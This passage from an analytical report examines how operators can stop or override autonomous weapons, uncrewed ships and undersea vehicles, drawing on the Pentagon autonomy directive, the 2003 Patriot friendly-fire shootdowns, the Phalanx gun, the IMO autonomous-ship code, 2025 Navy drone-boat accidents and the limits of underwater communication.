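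The directive also applies the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The principle doesn't specify who does the deactivating or how fast. Read broadly, it would require an off switch for every weapon that uses AI, but a programme office might argue that it is enough for software to shut itself down, or for the office to withdraw the remaining stock after an accident. Ensuring that an operator can stop a munition diving at the wrong vehicle would take a much more specific requirement.

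The directive doesn't cover mines, although a mine attacks whatever sets it off and usually nobody can stop it. It also exempts munitions that an operator steers by hand and unarmed vehicles, so other rules govern the emergency stop that an uncrewed supply truck needs to avoid running over a soldier.

### Weapons that skip senior review

Most new autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before the military fields them. The officials check, among other things, that the design allows for human judgement and that the weapon will end an engagement or prompt for input when it can't stay within its limits.

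Several kinds of weapon skip this review. Semi-autonomous weapons do, as do autonomous ones that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. So do two groups of operator-supervised defences, which may select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment:

- Weapons that protect bases with people in them, or crewed ships and vehicles, against attacks that are too fast or too numerous to handle otherwise.
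- Weapons that protect remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles on operations. The directive doesn't limit this exemption to fast or massed attacks.

The exemption is easier to justify for crewed ships and bases than for uncrewed vehicles. If a missile is about to kill a ship's crew, a slow decision can be as deadly as a wrong one, and the target is a machine. With an uncrewed vehicle, waiting might mean losing only a drone. Limiting targets to equipment also protects people less than it seems to, because crewed aircraft count as equipment.

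These weapons still go through testing and legal review, and programme offices must document why an exemption applies. In urgent cases, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive senior review for a weapon that would normally need it. Congress has enacted a section on notification of these waivers, according to *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The public sees little of the process. When reporters asked in 2023, the Pentagon wouldn't discuss the review of any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

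### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot air defence system shows why supervised defences deserve close review. It can engage aircraft and missiles automatically or wait for its crew to approve each shot. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot systems supervised by trained crews shot down two friendly aircraft within eleven days, killing three airmen.

Early on 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a US Patriot battery detected it. The battery's software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, flying straight at the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both men on board.

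A British inquiry found several causes. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so the crew relied on a neighbouring battery for contact with headquarters and had a poor view of the wider air traffic. The software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were too broad for Iraq because they covered weapons worldwide. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

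The crew could have withheld approval but had little reason to. Their screen showed the software's conclusion, and the only independent check seemed to confirm it. This was automation bias under severe pressure, because a minute's hesitation could have killed them if the missile had been real.

The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to a US F-16. The pilot, believing an enemy was about to fire, launched a missile that hit the radar. Nobody was hurt.

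On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet near Karbala, killing Lieutenant Nathan White. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon group that drafted the original 2012 directive, describes what went wrong. After the Tornado's loss, crews kept their launchers on standby so that the system couldn't fire without a human decision. Then a false missile track appeared, probably because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. A headquarters ordered crews to ready the launchers, intending only to prepare. But the system was still in automatic mode, and it fired once the launchers were ready.

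The standby setting worked as an override until someone lifted it without understanding what would happen next. The sailors on the USS *John S. McCain* similarly misunderstood their red button. A safer design would have required a separate order to fire after the launchers became ready.

A US Defense Science Board task force later criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was designed for heavy missile attacks, and called for more operator oversight. In the Iraq war, Patriots faced only nine ballistic missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had misclassified one friendly flight in 5,000 as a missile, it would have raised about eight false alarms alongside the nine real ones. Nearly half its alarms would have been wrong, even though it classified 99.98% of friendly flights correctly.

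To avoid shooting down the Tornado, the crew needed information that didn't come from the classification software, such as a plot of friendly aircraft or a call to the airbase. They also needed to know how often the software gave false alarms. A larger abort button would have done little to help. Aborting after launch would have required the same information within the seconds the interceptor was in flight. In US air defence orders, "cease fire" stops new shots but lets missiles already in flight continue, while "hold fire" also means stopping those missiles if the equipment allows it.

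### The Phalanx gun

The US Navy's Phalanx is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun that serves as a ship's last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it finds, tracks and fires at targets without human approval.

A sailor who had to confirm each target before a ship's gun fired would often be too late, particularly if two missiles arrived together. If the gun's radar begins tracking a missile 5 kilometres away and the gun opens fire at 1.5 kilometres, a missile flying at 300 metres per second covers the distance between those points in about 12 seconds and would hit the ship 5 seconds later. At 800 metres per second, the gun has to fire after about 4 seconds.

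The crew can still control the gun by deciding when to switch on its automatic mode and by ordering it to hold fire. Holding fire is most useful before the gun starts shooting, for instance when a friendly helicopter is returning to the ship. Current versions fire up to 75 rounds a second, so if a sailor takes one second to react, the gun can fire another 75 rounds. Whether the sailor has then stopped it before it does unacceptable damage depends on what is behind the target.

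In October 1989 the Phalanx gun on the USS *El Paso* shot down a target drone during an exercise, then fired again at the falling wreckage. Its rounds hit the bridge of the USS *Iwo Jima*, killing an officer. A person might well have recognised that the drone was destroyed, but not in time to stop the second burst. Keeping other ships out of the line of fire would have protected the *Iwo Jima* better than a quicker manual stop.

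Leaving the gun off is also dangerous. In May 1987, the frigate USS *Stark* had its Phalanx gun on standby in the Persian Gulf when two Iraqi missiles hit the ship and killed 37 sailors.

The case for letting Phalanx fire without approval is stronger than the case for Patriot. Phalanx has a short range, and few friendly aircraft fly straight at a warship at the speed of a missile. Patriot reaches tens of kilometres into airspace that friendly pilots use, and its crew often has longer to think. Yet both systems could count as operator-supervised defences and skip senior review under the same exemption. A better rule would depend on how many non-hostile objects are likely to come within the weapon's range and whether the crew has time to check them.

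### The revision of the directive

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon until 3 September to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered annual reviews after that. No revised text was public by early December, so the 2023 version remains the best public guide to what operators of US weapons must be able to stop.

The memorandum offers limited guidance on overrides. It calls for AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". This definition would cover both aborting an attack and fixing the software a week later. The memorandum doesn't mention ending engagements.

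The US government has to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company or adversary can disable an AI system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without federal approval. This addresses the fear of a supplier's kill switch, which also worried European buyers of the F-35. The rule makes sense for an army in battle, which can't have a supplier switching off its weapons. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault has to persuade the Pentagon to ground the weapon.

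A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions and requested answers by 26 June. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and how the Pentagon would stop adversaries from deliberately tricking hastily fielded weapons into causing it. He also asked whether adversaries might use such incidents to deprive the United States of its overseas bases, what protects civilians in host countries, whether allies receive briefings, and which staff work on preventing civilian harm. He did not directly ask whether operators will still be able to end an attack. Gallego describes the existing directive as ensuring that weapons "allow for termination", but this overstates what its wording requires, because a weapon that ends an engagement by itself can satisfy the rule on limits without letting a person end one.

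CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for changing the definitions so that software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike counts as a weapon system itself. If such software prepares a list of 50 targets and an officer has ten minutes to approve them, the officer gets 12 seconds for each. The weapon that strikes may be classed as semi-autonomous even though the important choice came from the software. *Trump's AI mandate*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, calls for relying less on definitions and hard-coding human control. That could work for a limit such as "don't fire without an authenticated order", but code can't ensure that an officer considers each target carefully.

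Congress may also pass a provision that Senator Mark Kelly added to the annual defence bill to keep humans in authority over lethal force (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'*).

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine is moving from requiring human approval of an attack towards relying on a human to abort it. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, describes a revision that the military approved in April 2026 without announcing it. The revision says humans initiate actions today, but describes future systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that fast warfare and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems, while acknowledging serious moral and legal dilemmas. The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical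 operational decisions. The doctrine and the response can both be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future. But if monitoring replaces approval, an attack will go ahead by default when the operator is not paying attention.

Monitoring takes staff, and the Pentagon doesn't have enough. *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, examined how the department carries out its policy on responsible AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026) summarizes the findings. The responsible AI office had filled three of its ten posts as of February, and 29 of the 64 efforts in its plan remained incomplete in April. A council meant to help parts of the department solve problems together didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

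The GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, including some for automatic target recognition. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, six had identified risks in operational use, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment. The sample is small, some projects were at an early stage, and finding risks is partly a sign that people looked for them. The answers about monitoring are more worrying, because someone has to notice unintended behaviour before anyone can deactivate the system for it.

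Faster approval could add to the strain. Hegseth's memo of 28 September, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, gives reviewers ten days to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons once they have the information they need. Services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Soldiers facing drone attacks have good reason to want faster approval, and repeating identical tests wastes time. But many of these weapons could also qualify as supervised defences and so skip senior review. Reviewers should treat a new mix of friendly traffic as a material change, because the Patriot's broad classification criteria might have passed a general safety review and still been wrong for the airspace over Kuwait.

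### How much control to require

In 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross called for binding international rules on autonomous weapons, because the user of such a weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, when or where. That makes it difficult to distinguish fighters from civilians and to weigh the expected civilian harm, as the laws of war require. The Red Cross also objects on ethical grounds to letting sensors and software replace a human decision to kill.

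The Red Cross's proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users can't adequately predict. It would restrict the rest to certain targets, areas, durations and situations, such as places without civilians. It would also require effective supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Combining advance limits with an override is sensible because each can cover some failures of the other.

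Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2014, in a forum that works by consensus. In May 2025, the chair circulated a draft that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". It listed measures such as limits on targets, duration and area, and mechanisms that make a weapon destroy or deactivate itself. In September 2025, 42 states said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft. Governments disagree about the ideas of "judgement" and "control", and the term "context-appropriate" allows them to dispute whether a particular weapon needs an abort.

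The United States has preferred "judgment" to "control". In a 2018 paper for the talks, it argued that an operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has control over the weapon but exercises little judgment. A commander who carefully chooses a weapon and its limits, then lets it work, might exercise more. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado had control but exercised little judgment. The argument's weakness is that judgment before launch can't account for what happens afterwards, such as who will be driving along a targeted road twenty minutes later.

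Some critics make the opposite objection, that the ability to abort an attack gives humans too little control. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist who campaigns against autonomous weapons, ranks human involvement in five levels, from a person who deliberates over each target to a weapon that attacks with nobody involved. At the level just above full autonomy, a person has a short time to veto an attack. Sharkey considers this unacceptable. The attack goes ahead unless the operator finds a reason to stop it, often within seconds, and operators tend to assume that the machine is right.

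That criticism is convincing for most attacks, but Phalanx is an exception. Its crew can't deliberate over each missile, and the attack on the *Stark* shows how dangerous waiting can be. The exception applies only when an incoming threat leaves no time to decide, which is rarely the case for an army hunting for targets. If a munition can circle for twenty minutes, an operator can usually take thirty seconds to approve the target, and should still be able to wave the munition off if something changes during the dive.

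Jamming is the better argument for letting a munition attack without approval, because it can cut the link an operator needs to see the target and approve the attack. Limits set in advance can be adequate on open water where only warships are sailing. Over a town road, where the next vehicle may be a bus, the munition should turn away when it loses the link.

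## Ships and undersea vehicles without crews

A loitering munition that loses its link must come down within hours, but a cargo ship can lose its link a week from port, and an undersea vehicle loses radio contact every time it dives. Ships and undersea vehicles usually have more time to spare than cars or aircraft. However, there are few good places to stop at sea, and a stop order may never reach a submerged vehicle.

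### What a stop does at sea

A ship has no brakes, so it stops by reversing its propeller. The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, generally allows a ship 15 times its length to stop this way from close to full speed. That is 3 kilometres for a 200-metre freighter and about 630 metres for a 42-metre naval drone ship. If the stop command only cuts the engine, the ship coasts further and becomes harder to steer as the flow of water past the rudder weakens.

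A ship drifts once its engines stop. If it drifts at 1 knot (1.9 km/h) toward a coast 6 nautical miles away, it has six hours before it runs aground, which may be long enough for a tug to arrive. An anchor could hold it in shallow water, but most of the ocean is too deep, because a ship has to let out chain several times as long as the water is deep and many ships carry only around 300 metres.

A drifting ship still has duties to other vessels. Under the international collision regulations, known as COLREG, a ship is "underway" unless it is at anchor, tied up or aground, and a ship that is underway has to keep a lookout and give way when the rules require it. COLREG makes an exception for a vessel "not under command", which is one that exceptional circumstances have left unable to manoeuvre. Such a vessel shows two red lights, and others keep clear. A ship with working engines that somebody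 ashore has stopped probably doesn't qualify. A stop therefore has to leave the sensors, lights and steering on, and the ship ready to move again.

Stopping a ship can cause a collision. When two ships are on crossing courses, one must give way, often by turning to pass behind the other, and the other must hold its course and speed. If the second ship stops, it may end up in the path of the ship trying to avoid it. In other encounters, COLREG requires a ship to slow down or stop to gain time. An operator therefore has to consider the consequences before pressing stop, unlike a factory worker shutting off a machine.

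### The new code for autonomous ships

In May 2026 IMO adopted its first safety code for autonomous ships, the MASS Code (for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships). According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the code applies to cargo ships and took effect on 1 July, but is not mandatory. Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026) reports that IMO expects to adopt a mandatory version by July 2030, to take effect in January 2032.

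The full text of the code, in IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on its 111th session* (2026), defines "override" as taking over control of functions that are under autonomous or remote operation. The means of overriding the navigation system should be simple to operate, independent of that system, and able to take control immediately. The code has no separate requirement for an emergency stop. SOLAS, the main treaty on ship safety, already requires an emergency stop on the bridge for the main engine, independent of the bridge's own controls. A ship without a bridge would need some equivalent.

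Every ship under the code has a human master, even when software is operating it, and the master should have the means to intervene when necessary. The master may work from a remote operations centre, but should be on board if anyone else is. Only one master at a time is responsible for a ship, and only one place can control it at a time. Both the ship and the centre should clearly show where the ship is being controlled from. Before the USS *John S. McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, its helmsman didn't realise that steering control had moved to another station on the bridge.

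The code also calls for giving operators "ample time" to understand the situation before they take control, but it doesn't specify how long that is or how many ships one master may be responsible for. Suppose a master is responsible for six ships, and all of them run into fog and need help at the same time. If the master takes ten minutes to understand each ship's situation, the last ship waits 50 minutes and, at 12 knots, travels 10 nautical miles in that time.

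A ship that leaves the conditions it can safely operate in should enter a "fallback state", the maritime counterpart of a minimal risk condition. The owner defines this state in advance, including how the ship enters and recovers from it, and must show that it doesn't create an intolerable risk. Some ships will need more than one independent fallback state available at all times. The anchor should work remotely or automatically. If attackers get into a remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should cut the centre off, and the ship should enter a fallback state until a secure centre or someone on board can take control.

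Allowing several fallback states is sensible, because a ship near a harbour might do best to anchor, and one in a busy traffic lane to continue slowly to the edge. But the officer on a nearby ferry can't tell whether an autonomous freighter that has lost its link is about to stop, turn or carry on. The code provides for alerts to the freighter's own crew and remote operators, but not to the ferry. Ships already broadcast their position and status by radio, so the mandatory version could easily add an "in fallback" status that includes the planned manoeuvre.

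Under the code, operators should "always be able and prepared to take over", but the code also has provisions for a lost connection, when they cannot take over. This conflict is unresolved. During an outage, the master's decisions can take effect only if the master made them beforehand and they are stored on board.

### The US Navy's uncrewed ships

The MASS Code excludes warships and other government ships in non-commercial service, so navies set their own rules. DARPA developed the US Navy's first large test vessel, Sea Hunter. It sailed from San Diego to Hawaii and back in 2018–19, though technicians from an escort vessel boarded briefly to check the machinery. In 2026 it travelled more than 2,000 nautical miles autonomously from Pearl Harbor to San Diego, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities* (2026).

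Another Pentagon office built the Ghost Fleet Overlord vessels, which The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Retools its Unmanned Programs for Speed* (2025) describes as a crewboat series. In 2020 one of them, *Ranger*, sailed about 4,700 nautical miles from the Gulf Coast to California, with 97% of the voyage in autonomous mode. The other 3% would be about 140 nautical miles, about a third of which was the Panama Canal, where people steered. The reasons people took over for the rest would be better evidence of the need for an override than the mileage is.

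Bloomberg's *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first* (2026) reports that Sea Hunter's sister ship Seahawk left San Diego in late September 2026 with the aircraft carrier USS *Theodore Roosevelt* and its escorts. If Seahawk's main communications link fails, it can switch to another, and in tests it followed its route without GPS. Sailing with other ships makes a stop much less risky, because one of them can guard Seahawk, put sailors on board or tow it. The Navy can't escort every uncrewed vessel this way. *US Navy to deploy unmanned systems with surface forces this year* (Fletcher, 2026) reports that the Navy's small uncrewed boats grew from four to hundreds during 2025.

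DARPA's USX-1 Defiant goes furthest in removing people. Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* quotes DARPA as saying that the 180-foot (55-metre) ship was designed with "no provision, allowance, or expectation for humans on board". DARPA says that in sea trials the ship reached nearly 20 knots, entered and left harbour under its own control, and practised refuelling with nobody aboard, using water instead of fuel.

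On an ordinary ship, the last resort when the electronics fail is a sailor who goes below and works the rudder by hand. Defiant has no crew to do this, so spare systems have to replace the engineer. Anyone who needs to override the ship must do so by radio, or wait for it to reach a fallback state and then tow it. The design may also make the ship harder to seize in hostile waters, because boarders presumably won't find a wheel to steer it with.

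### The 2025 accidents off California

Two accidents in the summer of 2025 involved much smaller boats. On 23 June, a support boat was towing an uncrewed vessel out of Channel Islands Harbor when the vessel's engine started. The vessel accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered him, and he declined medical attention. DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* reports that the Navy blamed an "inadvertent command" but didn't answer when asked whether a person or a malfunction had sent it.

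In July, a drone boat stalled during a Navy test. While officials tried to fix the software, another hit the stalled boat's starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Reuters obtained videos and reported that the boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the stalled boat as adrift and the other as approaching at high speed.

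A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents came from software failures combined with human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and autonomy software from outside suppliers. The Navy and both boat makers declined to comment.

Neither the Navy's statement nor the Reuters report establishes whether anyone had a working stop for either boat. Even a working stop would have been hard to use in the harbour. If the towed boat was 15 metres behind and accelerated at 2 metres per second squared, it drew level in about four seconds. In that time someone would have had to realise that a boat with its engine supposedly off was under power, and find the button. Physically disconnecting the engine with a switch on the hull before towing would have been far better, because no command could then have started it. The MASS Code includes a similar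 safeguard, but only for machinery that people on board are operating or servicing. The safeguard should also cover people in a boat alongside or ahead.

In July the stalled boat had become an obstacle, and the boat still moving was the one that needed to be stopped. At 25 knots it would have covered 150 metres in about 12 seconds, which is enough time for an alert observer with a good link to act, but not for someone busy with the stalled boat's software. A test team could assign one person only to watch for collisions, with a single command that slows every boat in the area. That command should bypass the interface between the boat and the outside software, because that interface reportedly failed in these tests.

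### Boarding and capture

A halted vessel can also be seized. In August 2022 an Iranian ship attached a tow line to a US Saildrone, a small surveillance craft, and released it under pressure from the US Navy. Two days later an Iranian frigate seized two more in the Red Sea and returned them the next day, according to NAVCENT's *U.S. Navy Statement on Iranian Incident in Red Sea* (2022).

Capture has become a greater risk now that the US and Iran are at war. In September 2026 Iran said it had trapped a US undersea drone, apparently a Dive-LD made by Anduril, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz. A US spokesman said the drone had failed more than a day earlier and was "dead in the water" when Iranian forces picked it up, according to Outlook India's *Iran Says It Captured US Submarine Drone In Strait Of Hormuz*. On 5 December Iran claimed to have seized a Corsair drone boat after disrupting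 its satellite and radio links. The US hasn't confirmed this, according to IBTimes UK's *Iran Shows Off 'Captured' US Drone Boat on State TV*.

If a boat stops whenever it loses its link, an enemy can capture it by jamming the link. Suppose a boat loses contact 20 nautical miles from an enemy patrol boat that can do 40 knots. If it stops, the patrol boat arrives in half an hour. If it heads away at 25 knots, the patrol boat needs 80 minutes to catch it, and by then the drone boat is 33 nautical miles closer to help. In dangerous waters, it is therefore better for a boat that loses its link to run for a meeting point and stop only there. On the way, it has to keep avoiding other ships at a speed where mistakes have serious consequences.

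A navy can also defend a halted vessel by force. A week after the Dive-LD incident, US forces destroyed two small boats that they said were trying to take a Saildrone, according to Associated Press' *US military says it destroyed 2 small Iranian boats* (2026). Iranian state media reported an attack on two fishing boats and said several fishermen were missing. Killing people to keep an uncrewed craft would defeat one of the reasons for using it, which is that nobody has to die for it.

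Alternatively, the navy can build vessels it can accept losing. The Pentagon said the Dive-LD was an older model without classified sonar or sensitive data. Military Times' *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026) puts the price of one at about $2.5 million, which is cheap for a naval vessel. Losing an armed boat is more serious, because whoever captures it also gets the explosives.

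### Why nobody can supervise continuously under water

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A radio signal falls to about 37% of its strength every 250/√f metres, roughly, where f is the frequency in hertz.

| Frequency | Use | Distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 MHz | AM broadcasting | 25 cm |
| 20 kHz | Naval broadcasts to submarines | 1.8 m |
| 76 Hz | A former US system for deeply submerged submarines | 29 m |

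Low-frequency radio reaches deeper underwater but carries very little information, and transmitting it requires very long antennas. Navies build these on shore, and the US Navy also has aircraft that trail a wire antenna several kilometres long. A submerged vehicle near the surface can receive these broadcasts but can't reply the same way.

Sound travels much further underwater than radio does. Its speed in seawater is about 1,500 metres per second, so a message and its reply over 10 kilometres take about 13 seconds. That delay alone wouldn't rule out an override, because a vehicle cruising at 1.5 metres per second moves only 20 metres in that time. The low data rate is a bigger obstacle. At 1,000 bits per second, which is reasonable for that distance, a 50-kilobyte picture takes almost seven minutes to arrive. A stop command needs only a few dozen bits, so a person on a nearby ship can stop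 an undersea vehicle but can't receive pictures fast enough to steer it around obstacles.

Ordinary acoustic modems can't reliably carry even a stop command beyond a few tens of kilometres, because layers of warmer and colder water bend the sound and echoes from the surface and seabed blur it.

For a military vehicle, transmitting also gives away its position to anyone listening. It can receive commands without transmitting, but its operators then don't know whether it has carried them out. A ship that sends an acoustic command reveals its own position and the presence of a vehicle nearby.

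A cable avoids most of the difficulty of sending commands underwater. Many heavy torpedoes trail a thin wire back to the submarine that fired them, so the crew can redirect the torpedo or shut it down. The wire is tens of kilometres long at most and can break, so it suits a run of several minutes but not a patrol of several weeks.

### Scheduled contact, timers and drop weights

Designers of undersea vehicles combine several measures that don't need a constant link.

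| Measure | What the vehicle does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled contact | Comes up at set times to report and receive orders | An enemy spots the antenna; an urgent order waits for hours |
| Mission timer | Ends the mission when the time is up | Fires too early, or leaves the vehicle somewhere bad |
| Drop weight | Releases ballast and floats up | Ice or a ship is overhead; the nearest boat is hostile |
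| Geographic bounds | Turns back at the edge of a set area | The vehicle is wrong about where it is |

The drop weight is the closest thing an undersea vehicle has to an emergency stop. Designers often hold it with an electromagnet, so that a power failure releases the weight and the vehicle floats up. But a vehicle that rises at 0.7 metres per second needs almost two and a half hours to reach the surface from 6,000 metres, the depth Anduril gives for the Dive-LD.

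Surfacing as an emergency stop works only if the surface is safe. In February 2005 the British research submersible Autosub2 did not return from a survey beneath the Fimbul Ice Shelf in Antarctica. An inquiry could not identify a single cause, but considered both a loss of power and an abort triggered on board. In open water, an abort would have brought Autosub2 up to a waiting ship, but under an ice shelf a vehicle that floats up is pinned against the ice. A better stop would not have solved this, and the safer response to most faults under ice is to turn round and head back to open water.

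Geographic bounds are less reliable underwater than in the air, because satellite navigation signals don't reach a submerged vehicle. The vehicle estimates its position from its speed and heading, and the error grows as it travels. If the error is 0.5% of the distance covered, a vehicle that has gone 500 kilometres without a fix may be 2.5 kilometres from its estimated position. Its operators need to draw the boundary at least that far inside any line it must not cross.

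The Orca, which Boeing builds for the US Navy, shows how these measures work together on a long mission. ExecutiveGov's *Top 5 UUV and USV Use Cases at the Navy* (2026) describes it as an 85-foot (26-metre) diesel-electric vehicle that can lay mines covertly. Boeing quotes a range of about 6,500 nautical miles for the prototype it is based on, a distance that would take three months at 3 knots. The diesel engine needs air, so the vehicle has to come near the surface to recharge, where it can also check for orders. If it recharges every two days and checks only then, a new order waits one day on average and two days at most.

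Australia's Ghost Shark, made by Anduril, is similar in size and designed for long, stealthy missions. In September 2025 the government ordered dozens of them for surveillance and strike, for A$1.7 billion. Both navies have understandably said little in public about how they would contact or recall these vehicles, since an enemy who knew the contact schedule would know when to look for them.

### What counts as an advance limit

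An advance limit is a bound on time, area, targets or behaviour that a person sets before launch and that holds when nobody can reach the vehicle. For an armed vehicle, it can take the form of a rule that the vehicle may attack only if

t < T, d > e, k ∈ K and b ∈ B

Here t is the time since launch, and T is the time allowed. d is the vehicle's distance inside the boundary, and e is the largest likely error in its position. K is the list of permitted kinds of target, and B is the list of permitted behaviours, such as attacking only below a certain depth. If any condition fails, or if the vehicle can't determine whether it holds, the vehicle doesn't attack and goes to a safe state that the person also chose. The vehicle must not be able to loosen any of the limits itself.

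Limits on an uncrewed vessel's time, depth, area and targets aren't equally dependable. A time limit needs only a clock, and a depth limit only a pressure gauge. An area limit relies on navigation, which drifts. A target limit depends on the software that picks the targets, so it fails if that software mistakes a trawler for a patrol boat. A commander who is unsure of the target recognition should therefore tighten the time and area limits rather than add detail to the target list.

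*CENTCOM has become a battle lab for unmanned systems* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the US Navy is developing "Delegated Autonomy Levels", which its chief, Admiral Daryl Caudle, says will define what a crewed or uncrewed unit may do independently. The levels depend partly on how well the unit can sense its surroundings, work out what matters, and act without waiting for headquarters. These criteria measure ability, but even a very able vehicle can be acting on orders that are three weeks out of date, so the levels should also depend on how long the unit has been out of contact.

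### Whether advance limits are human control

The argument for counting limits set in advance as human control is that control means getting the outcome a person chose, which people often do without watching the machine. A commander who confines a vehicle to one strait for two days, and lets it attack only submerged submarines, has made most of the decisions that matter. Unlike a missile crew with 24 seconds to decide, the commander had time to think and could take advice. The limits also keep working when the supervisor is bored, asleep or cut off by jamming.

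The argument against relying on limits set before launch is that they exclude only what somebody thought of in advance, while a person in control can change their mind. If a ceasefire begins, or a damaged submarine surfaces to surrender, the vehicle carries on unless one of its limits covers the case. The people who set the limits also can't override a particular attack before launch, because the vehicle hasn't chosen it yet.

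The 1907 Hague Convention on naval mines fits this second view. It forbids drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Its drafters expected control to end and set the one-hour limit to protect everyone else afterwards. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons does not cover mines.

Limits set in advance are never an override, but they can be a form of control while the facts the commander relied on remain true. Once those facts change, the limits are only a substitute for control. How long the facts remain true depends more on the place and the target than on the vehicle.

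The same treaty forbids torpedoes that don't become harmless after missing their target, so the law has required torpedoes to disable themselves for more than a century. At 50 knots (26 metres per second), a torpedo covers 10 kilometres in about six and a half minutes, then runs out of fuel and sinks, disarmed. In that time a fishing boat could enter its path, but a war is very unlikely to end. The crew chooses the target and when to fire, and their information is still nearly accurate when the torpedo arrives. This is human control in a reasonable sense, and a wire back to the submarine improves it.

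Torpedoes also show why a limit on behaviour matters. In October 1944 one of the USS *Tang*'s own torpedoes circled back and sank the submarine, killing 78 of the crew. Later torpedoes shut themselves down if they turn too far back towards the vessel that fired them, a decision no sailor could be expected to make quickly enough.

An armed vehicle out of contact for three weeks is much harder to defend. Suppose two civilian vessels a day pass close to it, and its software mistakes one in a hundred for a permitted target. The expected number of wrong attacks is

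encounters per day × chance of a mistake × days armed

which comes to 2 × 0.01 × 21 = 0.42, or about a one-in-three chance of at least one. For a torpedo that is armed for six and a half minutes in the same waters, the chance is about 1 in 11,000. And if a ceasefire begins on the fourth day, the vehicle goes on fighting for another 17.

A navy can shorten the time the weapon is live without shortening the patrol. The vehicle could stay at sea for three weeks under wide limits, watching and listening, while its permission to attack lapses 12 hours after each contact with its operators. If it makes contact every two days, it is armed for a quarter of the patrol, and the chance of a wrong attack falls to about one in ten. More importantly, the permission lapses if contact is lost, so a ceasefire takes effect within 12 hours even if nobody can reach the vehicle.

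A naval officer would object that this lets an enemy disarm the vehicle by blocking its contacts, and that coming up for permission exposes it. The vehicle can reduce its exposure by renewing its permission from a low-frequency broadcast, which it can receive without transmitting. It should accept only authenticated renewals, or an enemy could keep it armed after the vehicle's own side had stopped fighting. The risk of being disarmed by blocked contacts is still a real military disadvantage. A navy might accept it in a strait full of merchant ships but refuse to in a remote area during a declared war, where civilian traffic is rare and a missed submarine could sink a carrier.

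Minelaying calls for the strictest override requirement because recalling an Orca does not remove the mines it has already laid. The vehicle should need a new order shortly before it lays the first mine, and should bring the mines back if the order doesn't come.

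## Whether land, air, sea and undersea need different requirements

A navy may wait two days to send an order to a submerged Orca drone, while a robotaxi passenger may need to stop the car within seconds. Lawmakers could require every autonomous vehicle to have a working stop at all times, write separate rules for land, air, sea and undersea vehicles, or write one rule whose requirements depend on the vehicle and its use.

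### A stop on every vehicle at all times

The argument for a universal stop has four premises:

1. Any autonomous vehicle can fail in a way its designers did not foresee.
2. When it does, stopping is safer than carrying on.
3. Engineers can build a stop that a person can use at any time.
4. A rule without exceptions is easier to understand and enforce than one with categories.

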